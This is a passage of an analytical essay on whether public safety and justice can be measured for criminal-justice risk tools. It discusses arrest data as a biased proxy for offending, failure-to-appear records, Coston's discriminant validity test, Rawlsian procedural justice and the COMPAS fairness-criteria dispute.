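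Some disagreements of this kind may be permanent. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) argued that disputes over the proper use of certain concepts, such as art and democracy, never end but are still genuine, because each side has respectable arguments. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges, where the champions are whichever team plays best. One team concentrates on speed, and others care more about direction, height, swerve or spin. Every bowler needs a little of each, and the supporters of every team sincerely call their own side the champions.

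Gallie thought an essentially contested concept must credit people with an achievement worth having. The achievement must have several parts that people can reasonably rank differently, and changing circumstances must be able to alter what counts as achieving it. Each side must also recognise that others contest its use of the concept. Public safety seems to meet all of these conditions. It is a good thing with several parts, which residents and officials weigh differently, and a new kind of fraud or a new drug can change what keeping people safe involves.

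Gallie also considered the objection that the teams might not be playing the same game. One side might want fast bowling and another straight bowling, and they might think they disagree only because they use the same word. He replied that the contest is real if all the teams took their style from the same exemplar, some earlier team or tradition whose play they all admire. It is hard to say what the exemplar of a safe community would be, so people who argue about public safety may be partly contesting one ideal and partly talking about different things. In either case, the practical advice is to measure the parts separately and say which one a number refers to.

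In *A Theory of Measurement*, Cartwright and Bradburn (2011) approach the problem from social science and distinguish precisely defined concepts from *Ballung* concepts, which group loosely related things without a clear boundary. People define and measure *Ballung* concepts differently for different purposes, so it is hard to find one measure that suits everybody. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) give the example of "disability", which can mean different things for an individual, a policy goal and a variable in a psychological theory.

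In some measurement traditions, researchers don't assess content validity until everyone agrees on a single understanding of the construct. Jacobs and Wallach consider it more practical to state which understanding a measure uses. They regard disputes about how best to measure a given understanding as at least partly technical, but say that disputes over which understanding to use are about values and should be argued openly as such. A county that announces a 10% improvement in "public safety" because arrests fell by 10% has chosen one understanding of public safety without arguing for it.

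### What "public safety" could mean

In the simplest sense, public safety means that few crimes happen. On this view every offence counts equally, so a county with 60 bicycle thefts and 10 stabbings is safer than one with 100 bicycle thefts and 2 stabbings. Most people would probably say the reverse, which suggests that they care more about serious harm than about the number of crimes. The PSA's general arrest target is like the simple count because it ignores how serious the charge is. Its violent arrest target is closer to measuring serious harm, although violent offences also vary greatly in seriousness.

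Safety can also mean freedom from fear. If residents are so afraid of robbery that they stay indoors after dark, street robberies may become rare because few people are outside to be robbed. The crime count would then improve even though residents' lives had become worse.

A measure of public safety also depends on whose violence it counts. People injured by police or attacked by other prisoners in jail are victims of violence too. APPR's definitions count only arrests during pretrial release, so they leave out assaults in jail. A county could therefore lower its figures by jailing more people, even if the same violence then happened in jail instead.

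In *What Is Public Safety?*, the legal scholar Barry Friedman argues that governments have long treated safety as protection from violence and similar threats, although for most people being safe also depends on things like food, housing and health care. But a definition that broad might cover nearly everything a government does, and a measure based on it might not help a judge decide whether to release a defendant. A narrow definition may be right for bail hearings, but officials should then justify it for that purpose and not assume that it covers everything "community well-being and safety" involves.

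### Three records of crime

Even if public safety is defined as narrowly as possible, to mean few crimes, someone has to find out how many crimes there were. The main sources of crime data differ in how much has to happen before a crime appears in them.

| Source | What has to happen first | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes known to police | A victim or witness reports the crime, or an officer notices it, and police write it down | Crimes that nobody reports or notices |
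| Arrests | Police also identify a suspect and make an arrest | Crimes that police don't solve |
| Victim survey | A victim remembers the crime and describes it to an interviewer | Murders, victims under 12, crimes with no individual victim |

Interviewers for the National Crime Victimization Survey, a large US survey, ask people aged 12 or older in a nationally representative sample of households about crimes against them and whether the police found out about each one. In 2019, only about two in five violent crimes in the survey were known to the police.

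The survey is clearly better than arrest counts for estimating how much violence a country suffers, but it can't supply labels for a risk score. Victims often don't know who attacked them, and researchers cannot link the survey's records to police files on particular offenders. Arrests are a poor count of crime, but each arrest record identifies a person. A builder who needs a "yes" or "no" for each past defendant therefore has to use arrests or a later stage of the same legal process, such as convictions.

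The substitution of a proxy for the outcome is easy to forget. Even *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a careful account of how predictions go wrong in practice, describes pretrial tools as aiming to predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the two separate by using *Y\** for the outcome that decision-makers care about, which nobody observes, and *Y* for the proxy that the system predicts.

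### Equal offending, unequal labels

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 released defendants, and in each group 300 people commit one offence. Police arrest half of the offenders in group A and 30% of the offenders in group B, and never arrest anyone innocent. The share of each group with a "yes" label is then

P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest, given an offence).

Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups commit a crime, but police arrest 50% of those offenders in group A and 30% in group B. The share of people arrested is then 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 in group A and 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 in group B. A system that predicted arrest perfectly would rate group A as 0.15 / 0.09 = 1.67 times as risky as group B, even though both groups commit crimes at the same rate.

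The usual checks would not reveal the error. The scores are calibrated, because 15% of group A are arrested, as predicted. More data would only make the estimates of 0.15 and 0.09 more precise. If a court restricted people with a predicted risk above 0.10, it would restrict everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

We can't work out true offending rates from the arrest labels either. An arrest rate of 15% could mean that 30% of people offended and police caught half of them, or that 50% offended and police caught 30% of them. Two groups can also have the same arrest rate even though they offend at different rates. If 18% of group A and 30% of group B offended, and police caught 50% of the offenders in A and 30% in B, both groups would have an arrest rate of 9% and look equally safe.

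Arrest labels are less misleading about frequent offenders than about people who offend once. If police solve each offence with probability *q*, independently of the others, someone who commits *n* offences will be arrested at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. For five offences, this probability is 97% in group A and 83% in group B, a ratio of only 1.17.

Low arrest rates distort a ranking only if the chance of arrest varies between groups or offences. If police solved 20% of offences in each of two groups, the labels would understate offending by the same factor in both, and groups that offended at equal rates would still have equal recorded rates. Researchers can investigate whether the chance of arrest varies, at least for crimes in which victims see the offender.

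### Arrests for violent crime

Many researchers have treated arrests for violence as the fairest available proxy for offending. Police have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for violence than for drug or traffic offences, and there is ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for those offences. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this assumption on police records from 16 American states for 2007 to 2016. They kept the roughly 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, and calculated how often each kind led to an arrest.

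Those records still omit crimes that never reached the police. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, tried to fill the gap with the national victim survey. They used 11,145 survey incidents to estimate how likely victims are to report a crime, given details such as the type of offence, any injury, and the ages, sexes and races of the people involved. They then applied those estimates to about 3.3 million incidents in police files. If victims report half of all crimes of a certain kind, each one in the files is counted as two.

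| Offence | Arrests per 100 crimes known to police (2021 paper): white offenders / Black offenders | Estimated arrests per 100 crimes committed (2023 paper): white offenders / Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73 / 67 | Not covered |
| Rape (2021); all sex offences (2023) | 27 / 25 | 5 / 5 |
| Robbery | 36 / 19 | 17 / 9 |
| Aggravated assault | 62 / 44 | 34 / 25 |
| Simple assault | 57 / 43 | 22 / 18 |

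In these numbers, robberies and assaults with white offenders led to arrest more often than those with Black offenders. They are evidence against the simple explanation that police arrest Black offenders more readily and so make them look more dangerous than they are. Differences in reporting don't reverse the pattern. In 2023, police learned of an estimated 48% of violent offences by Black offenders and 44% of those by white offenders, a difference that is not statistically significant. An estimated 17% of violent offences by Black offenders and 21% of those by white offenders ended in arrest.

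In Tennessee, the arrest rate for simple assault was 20 percentage points higher for white offenders than for Black offenders. Much of this gap reflects where people live, so it doesn't show that police are lenient towards Black offenders. Police in Memphis made an arrest in only 26% of cases, compared with 54% in and around Nashville, and within each area the rates for the two races were similar. About half of the state's incidents with Black offenders happened in Memphis, compared with only 5% of those with white offenders. Across the other states too, police agencies with a larger share of Black offenders tended to make fewer arrests per crime.

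Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations. Police may put less effort into less serious violence when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The records don't show which is right, and differences in how agencies record crimes could also play a part. Most of the assaults were between people of the same race, so when police solve fewer of them in a mostly Black city, most of the victims whose attackers go free are Black. A system trained on arrests would rate people there as less dangerous because fewer of the assaults lead to an arrest.

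Once the 2023 analysis accounted for other details of each crime, the racial gaps in arrests for assault and sex offences nearly vanished. For robbery, the odds of arrest remained 23% higher for white offenders. These figures call for caution because, in both papers, the estimated effect of race changed size, and sometimes direction, depending on which crimes the researchers included. A single estimate of the effect of race on arrest would not show this variation.

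Both analyses have other weaknesses. Police usually recorded Hispanic people as white and may sometimes have arrested the wrong person. The 16 states, which do not include New Mexico, do not represent the country. The 2023 estimates also assume that two crimes with the same recorded details are equally likely to become known to the police wherever they happen. The figures for sex offences are especially uncertain because victims report so few of them.

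The gaps in the chance of arrest between places and between offences are larger than most of the gaps between races. If people in Memphis and Nashville committed simple assault at the same rate, the arrest figures would make people in Nashville look about twice as dangerous as people in Memphis. An aggravated assault by a white offender is nearly seven times as likely to lead to an arrest as a sex offence, so a tool trained on arrests will tend to underestimate the risk posed by people who commit sex offences. Most tools also use earlier arrests as a predictor, and these have the same defect as later ones.

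A single adjustment for race would therefore not be enough to correct the labels. For robbery, these results imply that arrests understate offending by Black defendants relative to white defendants. For drug offences, arrests probably overstate it, and the PSA's general target counts both kinds of offence. Police also use past data to decide where to search most, which can further distort later arrest data.

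### Missed hearings and flight

Bail law also aims to bring defendants back to court, and court records seem to measure this much better than they measure public safety. A clerk knows whether someone came to a hearing. If the construct is attendance, a record of missed hearings measures it almost directly, though the PSA counts an absence only when the court responds to it.

But officials and lawyers often speak of "flight risk", which is a different construct. In *Defining Flight Risk*, the legal scholar Lauryn Gouldin distinguishes between defendants who leave the area to escape prosecution, those who stay nearby but deliberately avoid court, and those who miss a hearing for more ordinary reasons. Someone who couldn't find childcare gets the same label as someone who left the country. The label lacks content validity as a measure of flight because it includes many missed hearings that don't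 involve flight.

The failure-to-appear rate can also change when there is no obvious reason for flight to change. Bernalillo's rate rose from about a fifth of cases to a third after extra hearings became mandatory, and the added hearings alone could produce a rise of that size. If a defendant has a 5% chance of missing any given hearing, perhaps because of an unreliable car, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%, over four hearings and 34% over eight, even though the defendant is no more likely to flee.

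People who miss court for different reasons need different remedies. A text message may be enough for someone who forgets, and a lift to court may be enough for someone without transport, but neither would stop someone determined to flee. A judge who reads a high failure-to-appear score as a high risk of flight may jail someone who only needed a reminder. To measure flight itself, a court would have to record why people missed hearings and whether they came back. Flight may also be so rare that a single county would have few cases to learn from.

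### Testing whether a score predicts the wrong thing

Researchers found most of these problems by comparing the labels with an outside source. Without such a source, they may still be able to check whether a system is predicting something it shouldn't. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns discriminant validity into a statistical test for this purpose.

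The analyst names one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for the construct, and an impermissible one, such as race. The test then asks whether the score predicts the permissible outcomes better. Some ability to predict the impermissible outcome is acceptable, since the two may be correlated in the world. The procedure has four steps:

1. Convert the score into a separate probability for each outcome, using cases set aside for this purpose.
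2. For every person in a new sample, calculate a penalty for each outcome, which is larger the less probability the forecast gave to what was true of that person.
3. Compare the penalties for the impermissible outcome with the penalties for the permissible ones.
4. Pass the score only if the penalties for the impermissible outcome are larger by more than chance would explain.

Coston compares this test to a placebo. Researchers doubt a drug if patients improve just as much on sugar pills, and they should doubt that a score measures success if it predicts race just as well. Anyone who claims that the score measures success has the burden of proof. Passing the test is evidence that the score predicts permissible outcomes better than impermissible ones such as race, but failing is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small to show a real difference.

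Coston first tried the test on a model that uses admission-test scores and college grades to predict whether law students' first-year grades will be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender. It failed for race, and so did a version that Coston trained to hide race.

The failure for race is weaker evidence than it seems. About 93% of the people in the data were white, which makes race easy to predict. If the score were just random numbers, the best forecast would be a 93% chance of being white for everybody, with an average penalty of about 0.25 under the logarithmic penalty that Coston uses. The best forecast for above-median grades would be 50%, with an average penalty of about 0.69. Random numbers would therefore appear to predict race better than grades, and would fail the test too. Coston says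 that converting the score separately for each outcome prevents differences in base rates from distorting the comparison, but the conversion doesn't remove this distortion.

A different figure in the paper avoids this problem. The model gives a randomly chosen white student a higher score than a randomly chosen non-white student 89% of the time, but it ranks a student with above-median first-year grades over one without them only 63% of the time. Random scoring would give 50% on both. Even if the formal test is flawed, this is a good reason to worry that the model separates students by race better than by the outcome it was built to predict.

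The second trial used COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Rearrest within two years was the permissible outcome, and being under 25 and being Black were the impermissible ones. Coston allowed age as a predictor but wanted to know whether the score measured anything beyond youth. The score failed the test for age. Under-25s were a minority of the defendants, so the base rate may again explain part of the result, but the simpler ranking figures are still concerning because they are nearly equal, at 70% for rearrest and 69% for being under 25.

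COMPAS narrowly failed for race. The *p*-value was 0.0255, and because there were two tests, it had to be no higher than 0.025 to pass. A slightly larger sample or a slightly looser significance level might have produced a pass. The result therefore depended on the choice of significance level, which Rudner identified as a value judgement.

A clear pass would not have shown that COMPAS measures crime. Coston says so, and calls it debatable whether rearrest should count as a permissible outcome. The test compares recorded outcomes, so it can't detect an error they all share. In the example with groups A and B, a score could predict arrest far better than it predicts group membership, pass easily, and still rate one group as 1.67 times as risky as the other. The Broward data also leave out defendants whom judges kept in jail, although judges would see scores for them too.

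### How much of public safety can be measured

Court attendance is the easiest outcome to measure, provided that officials call it attendance and not flight. Arrests are also easy to count, as long as they are treated only as arrests. Police records probably count murder better than any other crime, since a death is hard to overlook and the count doesn't depend on catching anyone. Surveys give a fair picture of other violence across a whole country, but they record too few incidents to do so for small areas. The 11,145 incidents that Fogliato and colleagues used came from 18 years of interviews, or roughly 620 a year for the entire United States, so a single county would have almost none. A county that wanted to know whether its new bail policy had made people safer would need its own survey, which it could also use to ask residents how afraid they are.

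A court can only partly measure whether a particular defendant will offend. Arrests give some information, and more where police solve a similar share of crimes across the groups being compared. But dividing the arrest rate by the share of crimes solved doesn't give a person's true risk. If police in Bernalillo solved one offence in five, dividing the 30% arrest rate of defendants with the top score by one fifth would give 1.5, which can't be a probability. At best it is a rough average number of offences per defendant, and a few people may have committed most of them. A cautious court could treat the scores as a ranking by likelihood of arrest and ask, for each kind of offence, how closely that ranking is likely to match a ranking by likelihood of offending.

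No existing record measures dangerousness as a detention hearing must assess it, because that assessment includes a judgement about which harms are bad enough to matter. No record measures public safety as a whole either, for the same reason. A county could publish separate, reasonably accurate figures for serious violence, fear, and injuries in custody or at the hands of police. If violence fell while injuries in jail rose, residents could accept every figure and still disagree about whether the county had become safer.

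## Whether justice can be stated as an outcome

Courts are supposed to decide cases justly as well as keep people safe. A county can count stabbings, even if residents disagree about how much they matter. To count how many decisions are just, someone would first have to say what makes a decision just, and for some decisions that doesn't depend on the result.

### Three ways for a result to be just

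The philosopher John Rawls sorted procedures by whether a standard for the right result exists apart from the procedure. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in a reference book on Rawls, sets out his three examples.

When two people share a cake, one can cut it and the other can choose a piece. A fair result gives each person at least half by their own estimation, and this method guarantees it. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, which is also a standard independent of the procedure. No set of rules always achieves that, so a trial is imperfect procedural justice. A fair lottery has no independent standard. Nobody in particular ought to win, and the result is just only because every ticket had an equal chance. Rawls called this pure procedural justice.

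A predictive system could in principle help with a trial, because the defendant either committed the crime or did not. But labels recording which is true are hard to find. Court files contain verdicts, which the trial procedure itself produced, so a model trained on them would learn to imitate juries and judges, including their mistakes.

When places are allocated by lottery, there is no rightful winner for a model to predict before the draw. Suppose a city draws lots for 50 places on a housing programme with 500 eligible applicants. A model trained on earlier draws could do no better than give each applicant a 10% chance. The city could predict something else, such as who would become homeless without a place, but it would then be allocating places by need and would lose the kind of fairness a lottery provides.

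Morss argues, against Rawls, that we want pure procedural justice from criminal courts too. On that view, a conviction is just if the court followed a good procedure, and a model has no further fact to get right. This is hard to accept when an innocent person goes to prison after a faultless trial. But Morss's view fits some cases better than a concern with results alone. If police beat a confession out of a man who happens to be guilty, his conviction is correct but unjust. A just conviction seems to need both a correct result and a proper procedure, and the accuracy of verdicts measures only the result.

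*Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion* (Pruss, 2021) describes the case of Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant who received a high COMPAS score and a harsh sentence. He appealed because the tool's workings were a trade secret that he couldn't dispute. This was a complaint about procedure, and he could have made it even if the tool were perfectly accurate. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court ruled against him on the grounds that the score was only supplementary information and not the sole basis for the sentence.

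### Desert and prevention

Loomis's case also raises the question of what a sentence is for. On a retributive view, offenders should get the punishment they deserve for what they did, while on a preventive view, courts punish to reduce crime. A recidivism score estimates the chance of a new arrest, so it bears only on prevention. Pruss argues that when courts base sentences on facts unrelated to past crimes, such as a person's social background, they presuppose that punishment is for controlling crime. Pruss doesn't say which view is right, but objects that a court can commit itself to one of them just by adopting a tool.

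An example in *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) shows how widely risk and desert can differ. In Florida, 18-year-old Brisha Borden and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter worth a total of $80. Vernon Prater, 41, who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. The COMPAS risk assessment gave Borden 8 out of 10 and Prater 3. Over the next two years, Borden faced no new charges, while Prater broke into a warehouse and stole thousands of dollars' worth of electronics.

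The reporters used the pair to show that the predictions were wrong. Even if the predictions had been right, Borden, who had a much lighter record, wouldn't have deserved a harsher punishment than Prater for a theft of the same size. Making the score more accurate would not have made it a better guide to what either of them deserved. The same fact can even raise a person's risk score and reduce their blame. Being young adds points on the PSA, yet many people think the young are less to blame for what they do.

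A retributivist can define a just outcome as one in which each offender gets the punishment that fits the offence, but no later event reveals whether this has happened. Neither a new arrest nor a blameless life afterwards shows whether the sentence was too short or too long. Developers could use past sentences as labels, but the model would then predict what judges impose, which may not be what offenders deserve. A compromise is to set a minimum and a maximum sentence according to what the offender deserves and to consult predicted risk only within that range, though somebody would still have to set the range without using the risk score.

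Jail before trial can't be justified as deserved punishment, because the court has not yet convicted the defendant. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) describes detention based on risk as a form of "precrime", in which the state locks people up to pre-empt future offences. One objection is that this fails to respect people as responsible agents, who could still choose to obey the law. Anyone who accepts this objection will think there is no just outcome for a detention score to promote, however well it predicts. Narayanan doesn't endorse the objection, but thinks the public should debate it.

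### Whether a probable verdict is a just one

*The Probable and the Provable* (Cohen, 1977) gives a famous example against the seemingly obvious rule that a court judging a past event should choose whichever verdict is more likely to be true. There are 1,000 people in the seats at a rodeo, and everyone agrees that only 499 of them paid. There were no tickets, and no witness can say whether a spectator called A paid or climbed the fence. The probability that A did not pay is therefore 0.501. Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, so the organisers should apparently win a claim against A for the price of admission. By the same reasoning, they should win against everyone else and collect 1,000 admissions, even though 499 people had already paid.

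A system built to maximise the number of correct verdicts would rule against all 1,000 spectators. The evidence doesn't distinguish one spectator from another, and ruling against everyone gives 501 correct verdicts, while ruling for everyone gives 499. The court would make 499 people pay twice to get two more correct verdicts.

Cohen thought the mistake was to treat the two sides as dividing a fixed quantity of probability between them. He wanted courts to compare the strength of each side's case. In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, Ross lists many later explanations. According to one, statistics lack the right causal connection to the truth. A guard's report that A climbed the fence would exist because of what A did, but we learn nothing about A in particular from the head count. According to another, the evidence isn't sensitive to the truth, since the organisers could point to almost the same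 figures if A had paid.

Ross nevertheless thinks that civil courts should sometimes rely on statistics alone, because refusing can wrong the injured party. His main example is mesothelioma, an often fatal disease caused by asbestos. Many labourers had breathed asbestos dust while working for several negligent employers. A popular medical theory held that a single fibre could cause the disease, and nobody could tell which employer's fibre was responsible. Under the usual rules of proof, every employer would escape liability and the workers they had harmed would get nothing, but courts eventually made exceptions. Ross's argument is about compensation, though, and it would be harder to defend imprisoning someone on the same kind of evidence.

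*Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) objects that the gatecrasher case is unlike real litigation, because courts don't start with a defendant and then ask whether that person committed some unspecified act. Cohen's example may therefore be a poor guide to trials, but it is a better guide to pretrial risk scores, which do start with a person and estimate the chance that police will arrest that person for anything. The evidence behind these scores is also like Cohen's, since it consists mostly of how other people with similar records behaved.

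A judge who thinks it unjust to charge A on a probability of 50.1% should therefore hesitate to jail a defendant on the ground that 30% of people with the same score were arrested again. The cases differ in that a detention order doesn't declare that the defendant has done anything wrong, and there can be no eyewitness to a future crime. But in both cases the court burdens some people because of what others in their group did.

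### Constraints and rankings

A could also complain that the organisers' losses don't justify making a paying customer pay twice. Robert Nozick made a general argument of this kind about rights, which Brown (2011) explains in *Consequentialize This*. Someone who cares about rights might try to minimise violations, much as a utilitarian tries to maximise happiness. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it. He thought rights are side constraints, limits on what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including fewer violations. Suppose someone will kill two innocent people unless you kill one. The side constraint forbids you to kill, even though killing would minimise violations.

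Suppose a court's software counts each needless detention and each assault as one violation. If detaining a group of defendants would cause 10 needless detentions but prevent 12 assaults, the software recommends detention. Counting each needless detention as two violations would reverse that recommendation, but the software would still recommend detaining the group if doing so prevented 25 assaults. Even giving needless detentions infinite weight would not reproduce Nozick's view, because the software would still recommend jailing one harmless person to stop another court from jailing two. A builder who agrees with Nozick has to remove the forbidden options before the software compares any totals.

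Some philosophers reply that any moral view can be rewritten as a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes ranking the outcome of every act the view permits above the outcomes of the alternatives it forbids, then telling people to bring about the highest-ranked outcome available. An outcome here includes the act itself, so a world in which someone breaks a promise can rank low even if nothing bad follows. To capture constraints, the ranking also has to depend on who is choosing. Most people think that Abe shouldn't break a promise to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, although two broken promises are worse than one. Abe's own ranking therefore has to place his broken promise below their two.

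If the reply works, a system that maximises one quantity could in principle follow any moral view. The philosopher Seth Lazar rewrites his own theory this way to apply decision theory to cases where people don't know all the facts. But the ranking is built from verdicts about which acts are wrong, so a builder who doesn't already know which detentions are wrong can't learn it from the ranking. Critics add that the rewritten theory gets the explanation backwards, since a broken promise is bad only because breaking it was wrong. That may not matter if software only has to recommend the right acts, but it matters to a defendant who wants to know the reason for a decision.

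Campbell Brown argues that some moral views can't be rewritten as forms of consequentialism. He takes consequentialism to mean that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, and that an act is right if and only if no available alternative leads to a higher-ranked world. He proves that this definition is equivalent to three conditions combined, and each one rules out some familiar moral views.

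One condition, agent neutrality, is that the right choice from a set of options can't depend on who is choosing. Side constraints violate this condition. If either you or I must violate someone's right, the constraint requires each of us to leave it to the other. Giving everyone a separate ranking, as in Abe's case, avoids the problem, but Brown answers that there is then no single good for everyone to maximise. A court could still have software with its own objective, but a county could not give its police, courts and jail one shared total to minimise and expect each to respect its own constraints.

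Brown also shows that consequentialism rules out moral dilemmas, situations in which every option is wrong. A view with several absolute rights may imply that dilemmas exist. Software that maximises a score always has a top option to recommend, so an official would see an ordinary recommendation even when every choice wronged somebody. Some defenders of rewriting reply that a theory with dilemmas is implausible anyway. Others would allow circular rankings, with A above B, B above C and C above A, but no single score can represent such a ranking.

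The remaining condition, dominance, is that if one option is right and another is wrong when both are available, the second can't become right while the first is still available. Brown's counterexample is a rule that permits any option with at least 80% as much well-being as the best one. Given options worth 120, 100 and 80, the rule permits the 100 but forbids the 80, because 80% of 120 is 96. If a 60 replaces the 120, the 80 becomes permissible even though the 100 is still available. A bail rule would behave similarly if it required the least restrictive condition that worked nearly as well as the best one available. Text reminders might be enough at first, but if the county bought more effective ankle monitors, judges would have to order weekly check-ins instead. Software that gives each option a fixed score can't follow such a rule.

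### The COMPAS dispute

Most researchers who study risk tools have looked for statistical criteria that a fair tool should satisfy, rather than trying to rank outcomes by how just they are. The best-known dispute over these criteria is about COMPAS.

In 2016, Angwin and fellow ProPublica reporters obtained the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. The tool was wrong about Black and white defendants at similar rates overall, but in different ways. According to *What is “Fair”?* in Issues in Science and Technology, among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had received high risk scores, compared with 24% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants in the same risk category had the same rearrest rate. The reporters answered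 that this was not enough for people in the group that the tool more often wrongly flagged.

Both sides had described a real property of the scores, and a simplified example shows why a tool can rarely satisfy both ideas of fairness. Suppose a tool flags some defendants as high risk. Its precision is the share of flagged defendants who are arrested again. Its detection rate is the share of rearrested defendants whom it flagged, and its false positive rate is the share of defendants not rearrested whom it flagged. Now suppose two groups of 1,000 people have different base rates, meaning different shares who are arrested again, and the tool's precision and detection rate are both 0.6 in each group.

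| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, new arrest (60% of the row above) | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged (the row above divided by 0.6) | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 200 | 120 |
| No new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 0.40 | 120/700 = 0.17 |

For a base rate *b*, precision *p* and detection rate *d*, the general formula is

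false positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*)/*p* × *d*.

If *p* and *d* are the same in both groups, the false positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no false positives. A better tool narrows the gap without closing it. With precision and detection both at 0.8, the false positive rates fall to 0.20 and 0.09, but one is still 2.3 times the other. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that reducing false positives need not mean more false negatives. This is true when a better model is available, and everyone gains from finding one, but the formula still applies to that model.

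A county that required equal false positive rates from the original tool could raise the lower rate to 0.40. The tool would then needlessly flag 280 people in that group instead of 120, without helping anyone in the other group, and precision in the lower-rate group would fall to 39%. Or the county could lower the higher rate to 0.17 and keep precision at 0.6, but the tool would then flag only 26% of the people in that group who are later arrested.

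Another popular idea is to flag the same share of each group. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that this conflicts with equal detection and false positive rates. If those rates are *d* and *f* in both groups, the share flagged in a group with base rate *b* is *f* + *b*(*d* − *f*). When base rates differ, the shares can match only if *d* equals *f*, which means the tool flags people no better than at random.

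All these base rates are rates of arrest, which can differ between groups that offend equally often.

### Whether fairness criteria measure justice

There is a good case that these statistics measure part of justice. A harmless person jailed because of a wrong prediction suffers a serious loss, and the false positive rate measures how often a tool exposes harmless people to that risk. If the rate is nearly twice as high for Black defendants, somebody should find out why. Precision matters too, since a judge who trusts a flag that is less reliable for one group will restrict more of its members unnecessarily.

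Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* defends a modest version of this case, arguing that a criterion such as equal false positive rates is evidence of fairness rather than a definition of it. How strong the evidence is depends on what else people know about the system. Counterexamples show why a definition would fail. In one from the philosopher Brian Hedden, people receive coins at random, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then go at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts heads for every coin labelled above 0.5.

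One room has twelve coins labelled 0.75 and eight labelled 0.125. The other has ten labelled 0.6 and ten labelled 0.4. The expected false positive rates are 3/10 and 4/10, although nobody has treated anyone unfairly. The base rates are equal, since each room is expected to get ten heads, so unequal base rates aren't the only innocent explanation for unequal false positive rates. Fleisher thinks the example shows only that knowing about the random assignment cancels the evidence of unfairness. Nobody assigned defendants in Broward County at random, so the disparity there still needs an explanation.

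Hedden thought that calibration within groups survives such cases, but it has its own counterexamples. Fleisher imagines a city that gives every house the top score for lead paint, because children could be poisoned if a house is missed, while removing lead costs comparatively little. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead in their homes, so the same score corresponds to different rates of lead in different racial groups, but everyone gets the work done and nobody has a reasonable complaint. Conversely, a bank could deliberately exclude Black applicants by scoring people only on their postcode, and the scores might still be calibrated by race. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that we don't ordinarily think a lack of calibration makes hiring unfairly biased, and sees no reason to judge algorithms differently.

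The criteria are also averages over groups, whereas a court usually owes justice to a person. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the common claim that calibration by race makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone. Suppose that defendants with a given score have a 25% arrest rate whether they are Black or white, but that the rate is 35% among the young and 15% among the old. For an older Black defendant with that score, the rate is 25% by race and 15% by age, and calibration by race doesn't settle which figure the judge should use. Checking more groups won't solve the problem, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group. For any other predictor, someone could define a group made up of exactly the people it got wrong.

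Hu's argument shows that calibration by race can't guarantee that a score is right for an individual. The check is still useful because it can reveal that a tool overstates the risk for one race, a fault that a court should want to know about.

*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) argues that the criteria miss the source of an injustice. It compares two systems that tell police where to go, one based on historical crime data and the other on video footage. If police use either system mostly in minority neighbourhoods, the people there will suffer more false identifications and unwarranted stops. Yet the system based on historical data, which reflects past policing, seems morally worse even if both have the same error rates. The paper instead proposes a counterfactual test, in which the evidence is evaluated as if in a world without the injustice. Such a test would require agreement about which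 features of the present are unjust, which cannot be determined from error rates.

The implications of the conflict between the criteria are also unclear. If the criteria are only evidence, a court can weigh them like any other conflicting evidence. If equal precision and equal false positive rates are both absolute requirements of justice, most courts with imperfect tools face the kind of dilemma that Brown's consequentialist has to deny. *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* argues that feasibility matters in judging whether an algorithm is fair, but that its role is limited. That seems right here, because a county can't be blamed for failing to do the impossible but might still owe something to the people harmed by the errors.

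Narayanan's objection is more basic. He asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if the reporters had found no racial disparity in it. Comparing groups can show that a court treats some defendants worse than others, but not whether it gives any of them what it owes them, such as a chance to challenge the evidence or freedom from punishment for crimes they haven't committed. A county that jailed every defendant before trial would have a false positive rate of 100% in every group, so an audit comparing those rates would find no disparity.

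## How the choice of target decides who is selected

Auditors who compare error rates between groups count an error whenever a system predicts its target incorrectly. If the target is a poor measure of what the public body wants to know, they may find no fault with a system that selects the wrong people. The clearest evidence comes from American health care, where health systems used software that predicted patients' medical bills to choose who received extra help.

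### Using bills to find the sick

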